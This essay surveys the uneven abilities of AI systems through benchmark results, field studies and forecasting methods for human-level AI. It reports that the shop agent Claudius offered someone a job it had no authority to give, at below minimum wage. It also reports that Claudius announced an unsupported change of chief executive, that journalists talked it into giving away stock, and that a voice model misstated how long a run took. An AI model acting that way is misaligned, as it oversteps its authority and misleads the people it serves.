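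Another weakness with time has a simpler cause, a missing tool. A user asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run, stopped it seconds later and was told the run had taken just over ten minutes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the voice model had no tool to start a timer and that a fix would take "maybe another year". The model should still have said it couldn't time the run, but more training would not have given it a timer.

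Progress on physical tasks has recently begun to speed up. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores for RoboDojo, which tests how well a model controls a simulated two-armed robot. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in November 2026, compared with 29.8% for Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic also says the model is much better at controlling real robots, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for.

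That claim is too narrow to establish general improvement, because a model with no training on unscrewing a bottle cap could still have had plenty of training on other robot tasks. The size of the jump also makes it reasonable to suspect such training. Between the two versions of Fable, the RoboDojo score rose by 37 points, while the score on FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, rose by about 14. But the robot test may simply have a steeper slope, meaning that its scores rise faster as general ability improves. Epoch AI's index estimates a slope of this kind for each benchmark it includes, and a steeper one on the robot test could produce the same pattern without any targeted training.

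RoboDojo is also a simulation, so it can't settle Lee's doubts about the real world. A better test comes from Mercedes-Benz, where Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on live production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. At that rate, a robot handling 1,000 parts would get about 40 wrong. Whether this is good depends on how often people make the same mistakes and how easy the mistakes are to catch. Sorting is also among the more repetitive manual tasks.

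### Will the unevenness last?

Toner expects it to last for a long time, for reasons that lie mainly in the tasks. Besides the difficulty of checking some work, she gives three:

- **Context.** Programmers can paste a whole code base into a model. Toner contrasts this with a colleague who manages CSET's finances. That colleague uses several awkward university systems, knows which guidance is out of date, and knows whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or call them. A model that learned all this would probably have to start again at another university.
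- **Opponents.** A scientist and an AI assistant both want the work to succeed. Customer-facing software on the open web has to cope with people who are trying to trick it, and military systems have an enemy with every reason to do so.
- **Physical work.** Many definitions of AGI leave this out, but Toner argues that the boundary isn't clear. Her husband, a chemist, builds equipment by trial and error, and once had a takeaway container taped to one of his devices. A senior colleague could advise him by video, which would make the advice a "cognitive" task. Yet the advice is good because the colleague has spent decades in laboratories.

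Toner thinks her view is compatible with AI eventually surpassing people at most or all things, and with severe disruption before then. Her analogy is a box of hot and cold fluid. The fluid will eventually reach an even temperature, but for a long time it will contain swirling hot and cold patches, and anyone inside would mostly notice the patches.

The opposing view is that unevenness is temporary. Toner describes two versions. Some people expect "drop-in remote workers", systems that can do everything a human remote worker does, so that employers won't have to arrange work around AI's weaknesses. Others expect AI to automate AI research and then fix its own remaining weaknesses. As an extreme example, she cites a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner that labels GPT-2 a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high-school student, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. The chart gives each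 model a single overall level, which assumes away the unevenness that Aschenbrenner would need to explain.

A better argument for the same side is what AI researchers call the "bitter lesson": general methods with more computing power have beaten specialised ones before. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi quotes Alex Albert of Anthropic predicting that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too". On RoboDojo, Fable 5.2 does outperform most systems built specifically to control robots. ARC-AGI-3 was a standard example of AI's limits, and Astra now plays it more efficiently than most people. Both cases favour the idea that gaps close once models improve enough, though targeted training could also explain them.

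Some causes of unevenness should last longer than others. Current systems discard their reasoning and receive input in awkward forms, but developers can change both, as the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses show for memory. Slow feedback and unwritten knowledge are part of the work itself, so they will affect any learner, however advanced.

But they affect people too. A manager also waits years to learn whether a strategy worked, and a new employee at CSET has to find out which guidance is out of date. Scarce feedback can therefore keep an AI worse at strategy than at mathematics, but it keeps the AI worse than people at strategy only if people learn more from the same experience. For now they seem to, judging by the students and agents in Guo's preprint. An AI that learned as efficiently as people could go further than they do, because thousands of copies could pool their results.

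Pooling doesn't help in the same way against opponents. If every copy has the same weakness, someone who finds an attack on one can use it on all of them. In the Go programs, such weaknesses persisted despite superhuman average play and repeated training against them. Of Toner's reasons, this one has the best experimental support.

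## What happens when uneven systems do real work

A weakness matters to an employer only if it comes up in the work and nobody catches it. Field studies, which follow AI through real or realistic jobs, give some idea of how often that happens. Their results are harder to interpret than test scores because they also depend on the system's tools, what people allow it to do and how they organise the work around it.

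### Consultants with GPT-4

The study that gave the jagged frontier its name is now mostly of historical interest. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), the working paper came out in September 2023 and a peer-reviewed journal published it in March 2026, when GPT-4 was several generations old.

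Some of the consultants worked on 18 tasks about launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas and writing a press release. Those given GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% higher. Consultants who had scored below average on an earlier task improved by 43%, and those who had scored above average by 17%.

Other consultants had to advise a company on its brands, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The interviews contained details that changed what the figures seemed to imply, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. About 84% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60–70% of those with it.

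Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose this task because they expected GPT-4 to fail at it, so the result doesn't show how often consultants face such tasks. The result also reflects the consultants' judgment as well as GPT-4's ability, because those with access could have ignored GPT-4 and done as well as everyone else. They did worse because they trusted it on the wrong task, which suggests that even professionals can't always tell where a system's weaknesses are.

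### Claude as a shopkeeper

GPT-4 only advised the consultants. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a model make the decisions itself. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose what to sell, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

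Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products and refused orders for harmful ones, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, an office craze, for less than it paid. When an employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who were about 99% of the customers, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes but offered them again within days.

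None of these decisions requires expert knowledge. Anthropic nevertheless attributed many of the mistakes to poor scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions around the model, and tried to improve it. By its second *Project Vend* report, in December 2025, Anthropic had moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It had also given Claudius software for tracking customers, a web browser, and a record of what each item had cost, and required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with losses mostly disappeared.

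Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of this came from better models. Staff had also begun to tire of pushing for discounts, and Andon Labs had bought a laser etching machine that made it easier to profit from engraved cubes.

One of the changes may have made things worse. Anthropic gave Claudius an AI manager, Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and the number of refunds tripled. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

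Both agents were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be bought in January, until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Few human shopkeepers would know about that law either. Claudius also made mistakes that are harder to excuse. It offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire. It also announced that an employee had become the chief executive, based on a vote for which nobody had given any evidence.

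Anthropic also let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test the agent. They talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The reporters induced these failures, but a shopkeeper can't assume they would be rare, because any customer can ask for a discount.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a full-sized shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and two employees to manage. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, made nearly all the decisions about design, stock and hiring, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Luna failed to schedule anyone for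 opening day, then got an employee to come in at the last minute. People signed the lease and helped with the permits, and Andon Labs legally employed the staff and guaranteed their pay.

The shop soon lost about $13,000, and Luna calculated that it had to earn about $500 a day to break even, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna dismissed an employee in August. Barmann's *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026) reported the dismissal and complained that the shop has no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs. A month later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an SFGate account of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

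PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) was much more favourable about another Andon Labs agent, which runs a café in Stockholm. But the article appeared only about two weeks into the experiment, when curiosity alone might have brought people in.

The losses at Andon Market are poor evidence of a deficit in Luna's abilities. Rent alone is about $250 a day, half of what Luna said it needed, and humans agreed to that rent. The street may also have little demand for candles and art prints. Nobody has given a human manager the same shop, budget and lease, so there is no human result to compare with Luna's.

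Individual decisions are better evidence, because forgetting to staff the opening day is a mistake however high the rent is. But a reader still has to separate what an agent can't do from what its owners don't let it do. For example, Claudius needed a person to make every purchase because Anthropic hadn't given it access to payments.

### Freelance projects

Unlike the shops, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) compares AI with human professionals, to measure how far AI's progress on benchmarks carries over to paid work. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork and include 3D models, floor plans, animation, audio and data analysis (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI succeeds on a project only if evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable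 client. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI succeeds.

The table gives results from the leaderboard and from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The number of projects is calculated from the percentages.

| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
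| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts Fable 5 slightly higher, at 16.1%. The difference is well within the sampling error, which for 240 projects gives a range of about 12% to 21%. The leaderboard has no scores for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% took less than a year, but the systems' budgets and tools changed along with the models. At launch, each project had a budget of $30. Of the three newest systems, Fable 5 had $150 per project and the other two had $50. All three also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a critic agent that sent poor work back for revision. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used the same scaffolding, so the gap between their scores better reflects the difference between the models, although Fable 5 had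 three times the budget, mainly because it costs more to run.

Nearly half of the failed projects in the launch analysis were of poor quality, and more than a third were incomplete. Some had corrupt files, or a house that changed shape between views. The percentages for the four faults add up to about 114%, so some projects had more than one.

The Center for AI Safety found that models' success on projects didn't fall as the time a professional needed went up. Current models take minutes to finish some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, but they can't do some jobs that are quick for a person, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game.

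In OpenAI's GDPval test from the same period, evaluators preferred Claude Opus 4.1's work to that of experienced professionals in 47% of cases. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* attributes much of the gap between 47% and 2.5% to the instructions, since GDPval describes each task in detail, while freelance clients leave a lot unsaid. That is plausible, but the two tests also cover different kinds of work, and a model that writes good reports may be bad at animation.

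The Remote Labor Index could understate or overstate how well AI does remote work in general. The tested systems couldn't ask a client what a vague brief meant, as a human freelancer can. But the index also leaves out projects built around contact with clients and projects whose results take a long time to judge, and AI may well do worse at those.

### One weak step

A client who receives a good animation with the last ten seconds missing has to reject it. In work like this, one failure can spoil everything else. If a job has n steps that must all succeed, and step i succeeds with probability qᵢ independently of the others, then

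chance of finishing the job = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If a task requires ten independent steps and each has a 99% chance of success, the whole task has about a 90% chance. If one step drops to 50%, the chance for the whole task falls to about 46%, although the average step still succeeds 94.1% of the time. If every step succeeded 94.1% of the time, the chance would be 54%. For a given average, the chance that every step succeeds is highest when the steps are equally reliable, so unevenness itself makes success less likely in this kind of work.

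The formula also explains why a low automation rate can rise quickly. Suppose every freelance project had ten equally difficult parts. A system with an automation rate of 2.5% would then get each part right 69% of the time, and one with a rate of 15.8% would do so 83% of the time. A system that got each part right 93% of the time would finish about half of the projects.

Real steps aren't independent, and people can often repeat a step that went wrong. With a second try, the 50% step succeeds 75% of the time and the whole job 69% of the time, if someone can tell that the first try failed.

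Coey (2026) points out in *On Jaggedness* that a system's best performance matters most when one success is enough and the result is easy to check, as with a mathematical proof. A system with a 5% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt has a 99.4% chance of finding one in 100 attempts.

### Giving the weak step to a person

For jobs where every step counts, Coey uses an economic model called O-ring production. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Output is the product of how well each task goes, as in the formula above. If it costs little to split up the job, each task can go to whoever is better at it:

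output = max(q₁ of person, q₁ of AI) × … × max(qₙ of person, qₙ of AI)

Suppose the AI succeeds 99% of the time on each of nine steps and 50% of the time on the tenth, and a person succeeds 95% of the time on each of the ten.

| Who does the work | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|
| The AI does everything | 46% |
| The person does everything | 60% |
| The person does the five steps that include the weak one | 74% |
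| The person does only the weak step | 87% |

The AI is worse than the person at the whole job, but the two together do far better than either alone. A test of full automation, such as the Remote Labor Index, would not measure this gain.

The third row is what Coey calls a messy job, in which tasks come in bundles that are hard to separate. If each bundle of five contained a step the AI does poorly, the person would be better at both bundles and the AI would contribute nothing. Coey expects employers to respond by making jobs less messy, because they can gain a lot by doing so before AI's worst performance reaches the human level. They could also design new sequences of tasks that use only what AI does well.

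Something like this may already be happening in freelance work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that clients are combining tasks in new ways and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. But clients with ambitious projects may be more likely to mention AI, so AI may not have caused the larger budgets.

Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, gives a medical example in *The Shape of AI*, on his site One Useful Thing. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. This took two days, compared with roughly 12 years of human work, and the results were more accurate than the human reviewers'. But the system couldn't open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but someone still had to deal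 with them.

Better reasoning wouldn't have removed that bottleneck, because the system lacked access. Other bottlenecks lie outside the AI. Mollick points out that even if a model finds promising drugs ten times faster, the drugs still have to go through clinical trials and regulators. A small share of work left to people can also take up most of the time. If people had to do even 1% of those 12 years of work, it would take one person about 30 working days, far longer than the two days the AI took.

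### When a bottleneck goes away

Bottlenecks can also make AI's progress look slower than it is. In the ten-step example, perfecting all nine strong steps would raise the chance of success only from 46% to 50%. Raising the weak step to 99% would bring the chance of success to 90%. Someone who watched only finished jobs would see almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump.

Mollick calls this a "reverse salient", a term from Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied how electrical systems developed. Hughes used it for a single technical or social problem that holds back a whole system. Mollick's example is presentation slides. Models could already summarise a book well, but they had to build slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Once Google's Nano Banana Pro could put accurate text and diagrams in an image, Google's NotebookLM could draw each slide as a picture, in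 almost any style.

Mollick expects many such jumps, because AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding their products back. He also expects each jump to leave new gaps. When he wrote the essay, for instance, users couldn't edit the new slides.

A jump also requires the other steps to be good already. If two of the ten steps succeed only half the time, the whole job succeeds 23% of the time, and fixing one of them raises this to 46%. The freelance projects with several faults would likewise have needed several repairs.

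### Fable 5.2 and gaps that are harder to see

Mollick tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026, and his account suggests what the weak steps look like in a very new system. He asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console, a task for which he could find no public instructions. Fable read the code that controls the keyboard, worked out how to use its keys, knob and joystick, and wrote six games, all on the first try.

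Mollick also told Fable to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before the projects went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. Fable estimated the chance of success at 20–40%.

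Mollick stopped before finding out whether the AI could run the business, partly because he worried that it would take customers' money without giving them much in return. His experiment is therefore evidence about planning, while Claudius and Luna, which ran on older models, are evidence about running a business day to day. Mollick suspects he could make a real attempt at the business with a few hours of human work a week.

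The gaps were easiest to see in the literature course, a website based on a course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick thinks the website would have taken people months to make, and he found no major factual errors. But after he called the first version boring, Fable produced a children's game with bells to ring. Fable also explained the rhythm and wording of poems confidently, without considering what Auden had said about them. Each problem took minutes to fix once Mollick pointed it out.

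This is one experienced user's report on tasks he chose himself. No human attempted the same work for comparison, and a human designer might also have needed three attempts to please him. Mollick also isn't sure whether the problems reflect a weakness in the model, a difference in taste, or his own failure to say what he wanted.

Fable didn't notice any of these problems, even though it had critic agents go over every word. Critics can help, as the Center for AI Safety found with freelance projects, but a critic built on the same model may miss the same things, as Seymour Cash did. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge in place of its human evaluators. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted only 6.3%. One of GPT-5.5's projects included an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator,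 but the 3D model was crude and unfinished, which only someone who opened it could see.

Coey suggests that splitting jobs between AI and people could take little effort if AI learned to hand over a task exactly when a person would do it better. To do that, a system has to identify the steps it does badly. If it can't, a person also has to check the steps it does well, which uses up much of the time saved.

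## Forecasting dates when abilities arrive at different times

An employer can give a person the steps of a job that an AI does poorly, but someone forecasting the year of "human-level AI" has to choose one date for a system whose abilities reach the human level at different times. That date depends largely on how the forecast treats the abilities that get there last.

### Three rules for reaching human level

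A forecaster can combine domains in at least three ways:

- Under an average rule, AI reaches human level when its average across domains matches the human baseline.
- Under a floor rule, it has to match the baseline in every domain.
- Under a paid-work rule, it has to match the baseline in enough domains to do most paid work.

The invented system below gains half a human standard deviation a year in every domain.

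| Domain | Share of paid work | Level in 2026 | Reaches the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming | 10% | +2.5 | Already there |
| Writing and analysis | 25% | +1.0 | Already there |
| Operating software | 20% | −0.5 | 2027 |
| Judging scenes | 15% | −1.0 | 2028 |
| Long projects with other people | 30% | −2.0 | 2030 |

Its average in 2026 is 0, so by the average rule it has already reached human level. By the paid-work rule it reaches human level in 2027, when operating software raises the share of work it can do from 35% to 55%. By the floor rule it does so in 2030. If long projects improved at half the speed, the floor date would move to 2034 and the other two dates wouldn't change. A large improvement in mathematics would raise the average without changing the floor.

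OpenAI's definition of AGI uses a paid-work rule, "most economically valuable work", and the ten-domain score of Hendrycks and colleagues is an average. The levels of AGI that Morris and colleagues first proposed in 2023 are closer to a floor rule. They compare a system with skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of those adults, an "expert" AGI the 90th and a "virtuoso" AGI the 99th. If the table's baseline were the median skilled adult, and all five domains had to reach each level, the invented system would be competent in 2030, expert in 2032 and virtuoso in 2034.

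### Five domains with an even chance each

Because forecasts are uncertain, it also matters whether the domains tend to reach human level together. Suppose each of five domains has a 50% chance of reaching human level by 2030. The chance that all five do so is about 3% (0.5⁵) if they are independent and 50% if they always move together. The middle column below assumes that the system's levels in 2030 are normally distributed and that every pair of domains has a correlation of 0.5.

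| What has to happen by 2030 | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average reaches human level | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| At least four of the five do | 19% | 33% | 50% |
| All five do | 3% | 17% | 50% |

The correlation between domains doesn't affect the average rule, but it greatly affects the floor rule. For five independent domains to have a 50% chance of all arriving by 2030, each would need an 87% chance. Two forecasters who agree on the trend in every domain could therefore still disagree about the floor if they disagree about the correlation, by as much as if one gave each domain an 87% chance and the other gave each 50%.

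In the same example, if each domain's arrival date is normally distributed around 2030 with a standard deviation of three years, the median date by which all five have arrived is about 3.4 years after 2030 when the domains are independent and about 2.4 years after when they correlate at 0.5.

This calculation depends on whether a forecaster who is wrong about one domain will be wrong about the others in the same direction. The strong correlations among benchmark scores don't measure this, because they describe how models differ from each other. A surprise such as a shortage of chips would affect every domain, while a failure to find good training signals for work that nobody can check quickly would affect only some. The second possibility is part of Toner's case for lasting unevenness. The right-hand column suits someone who thinks one underlying ability drives all the others, and a column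 further left suits someone who thinks developers improve abilities one at a time.

### Extending a line on one scale

Many forecasts avoid these choices by giving AI a single score and extending its trend, so the forecaster only has to decide which score counts as human level. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. A gain that would have taken four years at the old pace takes about 2.1 years at the new one.

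*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that nobody has a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements in ability. On a thermometer, going from 20 to 30 degrees is the same increase as going from 100 to 110, but test scores usually don't work this way. Someone who answers six questions out of ten correctly is probably better at mathematics than someone who answers four, but isn't 50% better in any clear sense. The scores can be used to rank people, but forecasting by extending a line also requires knowing how large the differences in ability are.

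The choice of scale matters for forecast dates. In the invented example below, each score on scale B is 2 to the power of the score on scale A, so both scales rank the three models and people in the same order.

| | Best model in 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | People | Date if the last year's gain repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2028 |
| Scale B | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 2032 |

The scores give no reason to prefer either date. The objection doesn't affect crossings that have already happened, because a model ahead of people on one scale is ahead on both.

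The gaps between models on Epoch AI's index depend on the S-shaped curve that converts benchmark scores into capability. Other curves fit the data about as well. For example, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% explains 86.8% of the variance, compared with 86.4% for the S-shaped curve. But according to the essay, a different curve would mostly change the small details and leave the broad trend alone.

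The author's more serious worry is that the tests change along with the models. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards concentrate on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which the newest models are good at, and separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks. Some of the acceleration in 2024 could therefore come from the choice of tests. The author calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the same pattern would appear if models really had started improving faster and the index had measured it correctly.

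A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* defends the index by saying that it uses more data, and more varied data, than its rivals. That is a good reason to trust its ranking of models, but it doesn't help much in judging the size of the gaps between them, because curves that imply different gaps can fit a large data set equally well.

### Time horizons in different domains

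The main rival to the index has a unit that anyone can understand. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, meaning the length of task that the model completes half the time. The length is how long a human professional takes. The chance of success on a task of length t, for a model with horizon h, is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's typical value is 0.6, so a model with a one-hour horizon has about a 35% chance at a two-hour task. To succeed 80% of the time, it would need tasks about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon.

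Treating hours as units of ability brings back the y-axis problem. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. On that scale, the gain between the two versions was larger than all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. The y-axis essay suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, which would make the number of doublings a fairer measure. On METR's tasks, each extra six percentage points of raw score corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon. The steep horizon curve and the much straighter index could then show the same progress on two scales.

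Time horizons allow a comparison between domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and to data on Tesla's self-driving software.

| Domain | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and software | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop software | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
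| Self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful, since longer videos weren't much harder | Not measured |

The levels are far out of date, but the table shows how distance and speed combine. A domain whose horizon is 50 times shorter than that of the leading domains is 5.6 doublings behind. If its horizon doubles every four months, it reaches their present level in just under two years, about the lag METR found for operating software. If it doubles only every 20 months, as in self-driving, catching up to that level takes more than nine years. An error about the lagging domain's speed therefore matters more than an error about its starting point.

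METR found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential. But its evidence comes mostly from domains that AI is relatively good at, and only the tests of operating software had short horizons, so the evidence can't show whether weak domains generally catch up. Benchmark tasks are also easy to score, which makes them easier to train on than most work. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in the data. METR points out that the date when AI automates the whole economy will probably depend on progress in the last skills it learns, so a floor rule needs evidence about the skills that METR couldn't measure.

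In its later *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expected horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. It also warned that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work, because the people it timed were more like new hires than experienced staff. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* gives an example of this spread. AI systems at the time completed little more than 40% of simple computer tasks that took people about two minutes, yet they could find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

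A 50% horizon also doesn't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports METR's rule of thumb that a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its horizon, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. More attempts would help only with the tasks it sometimes completes.

Wiblin divides work into clean tasks, with clear goals and quick feedback, and messy ones, like running a shop. He thinks one of the biggest open questions in forecasting is whether AI's performance on messy tasks is catching up with its performance on clean ones or falling further behind. Forecasters can't tell from the available numbers. On Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business, models' profits rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 over the course of a year, and the test's creators think a good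 human player could make over $60,000. AI will reach that figure in about nine months if profits keep multiplying by ten each year, but in five and a half years if they keep rising by $9,000 a year.

### A four-axis index with human baselines

Forecasters can track abilities separately by giving each its own scale. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes an effort to do this with 18 scales, anchored in the scores of people who represent the world's population. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has forecast dates using four scales.

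The lab began with a single scale. In General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, it added groups of people to Epoch AI's method as if they were extra models. One scale couldn't fit both, because people and models find different tests easy. In late August 2026 the lab finished a version with four abilities. In the standard form of such a model, a test-taker's expected score on a benchmark is

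c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

- θ₁ to θ₄ are the test-taker's four abilities.
- a₁ to a₄ are the benchmark's loadings, which give the importance of each ability and are always positive.
- d is the benchmark's difficulty.
- c is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options.

In this model a strong ability makes up for a weak one, so the model partly builds in the average rule. On a benchmark that draws equally on two abilities, with both loadings at 1, a difficulty of 1 and no guessing, a system with abilities of +3 and −1 would score 73%. If the benchmark instead required both abilities at once, with half the difficulty on each, the system would score about 17%. The lab tried a version of the model that required both abilities, but the calculations never converged. A mixture of the two versions converged only under heavy constraints and predicted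 scores less well.

Scores fill only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Many different sets of abilities fit data this sparse equally well, so the lab added two assumptions. The first orders the nine human groups where the order seems obvious. For example, domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and a committee is at least as good as any of its members. The second weakly favours improvement from one release to the next within a family of models, with more improvement over longer gaps.

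Repeated runs produced two different sets of axes without these assumptions, but all ten runs produced the same set when the model used both. With both assumptions, the model also predicted held-out scores far better than a single scale did. The lab then named each axis after the benchmarks that depend most exclusively on it and extrapolated from the best models' trend over the most recent year and a half.

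| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in late August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and a test of visual physics | Probably above average adults, below domain experts | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions | Above every human group, with 85–95% probability | Already crossed |
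| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro, GBAEval | About level with skilled generalists | Committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old tests | Unknown, because no recent model took the tests that define it | None |

These dates come from six of the ten runs. The other four found the same axes and fitted the scores just as well, but placed the human groups differently. On the agentic axis they put people 2.71 units lower on average, about eight times the uncertainty of 0.33 above which the lab usually left a model out of its forecasts. In these four runs, AI is about to pass every human group on the agentic axis, yet it is still below average adults in fluid intelligence. The lab says the choice between the two sets of runs moves its dates by a few months to a few years.

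The positions of the human groups are so uncertain because few human scores exist. Three volunteers supplied the average adult's score on the visual physics test. On a set of hard mathematics problems, one computer science student who doesn't especially like mathematics represents the skilled generalist, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad represents the domain expert. The lab's list has no human scores for the three benchmarks that define the agentic axis.

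This makes the agentic forecast hard to believe. On the Remote Labor Index, the best system matched the professional's work on only 15.8% of projects. An AI that beats a committee of experts should do far better, even though another professional wouldn't match the work every time either. The science axis has a different problem, which is that every model on it since 2023 scores above the human groups. The lab itself takes this as a sign that these tests reward broad recall more than the ability to do science.

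Under a floor rule with domain experts as the baseline, the main runs give a date in the first half of 2027, when the last of the three measured axes crosses that baseline. But each axis is a kind of average over benchmarks, so a system could surpass experts on all three and still do badly at a specific task such as judging everyday scenes. The index is a better basis for a forecast than a single scale, mostly because it shows which human measurements are missing.

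### How the wording changes the date

The effect of the rules is clearest in surveys that put two questions to similar people. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The 50% date for machines that could take over every occupation was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first. The gap may arise because the word "occupation" makes people think of the parts of a job that are hardest to automate.

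In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked them when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people eight hours or more. It also asked about AGI, which it defines very strictly. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI must outperform the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

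That rule sets a minimum for every occupation but allows some failures within each one. In an occupation with 100 equally important tasks, the AI could fail at ten. If those ten included the task that the whole job depends on, the AI would pass the test and still be unable to do the job.

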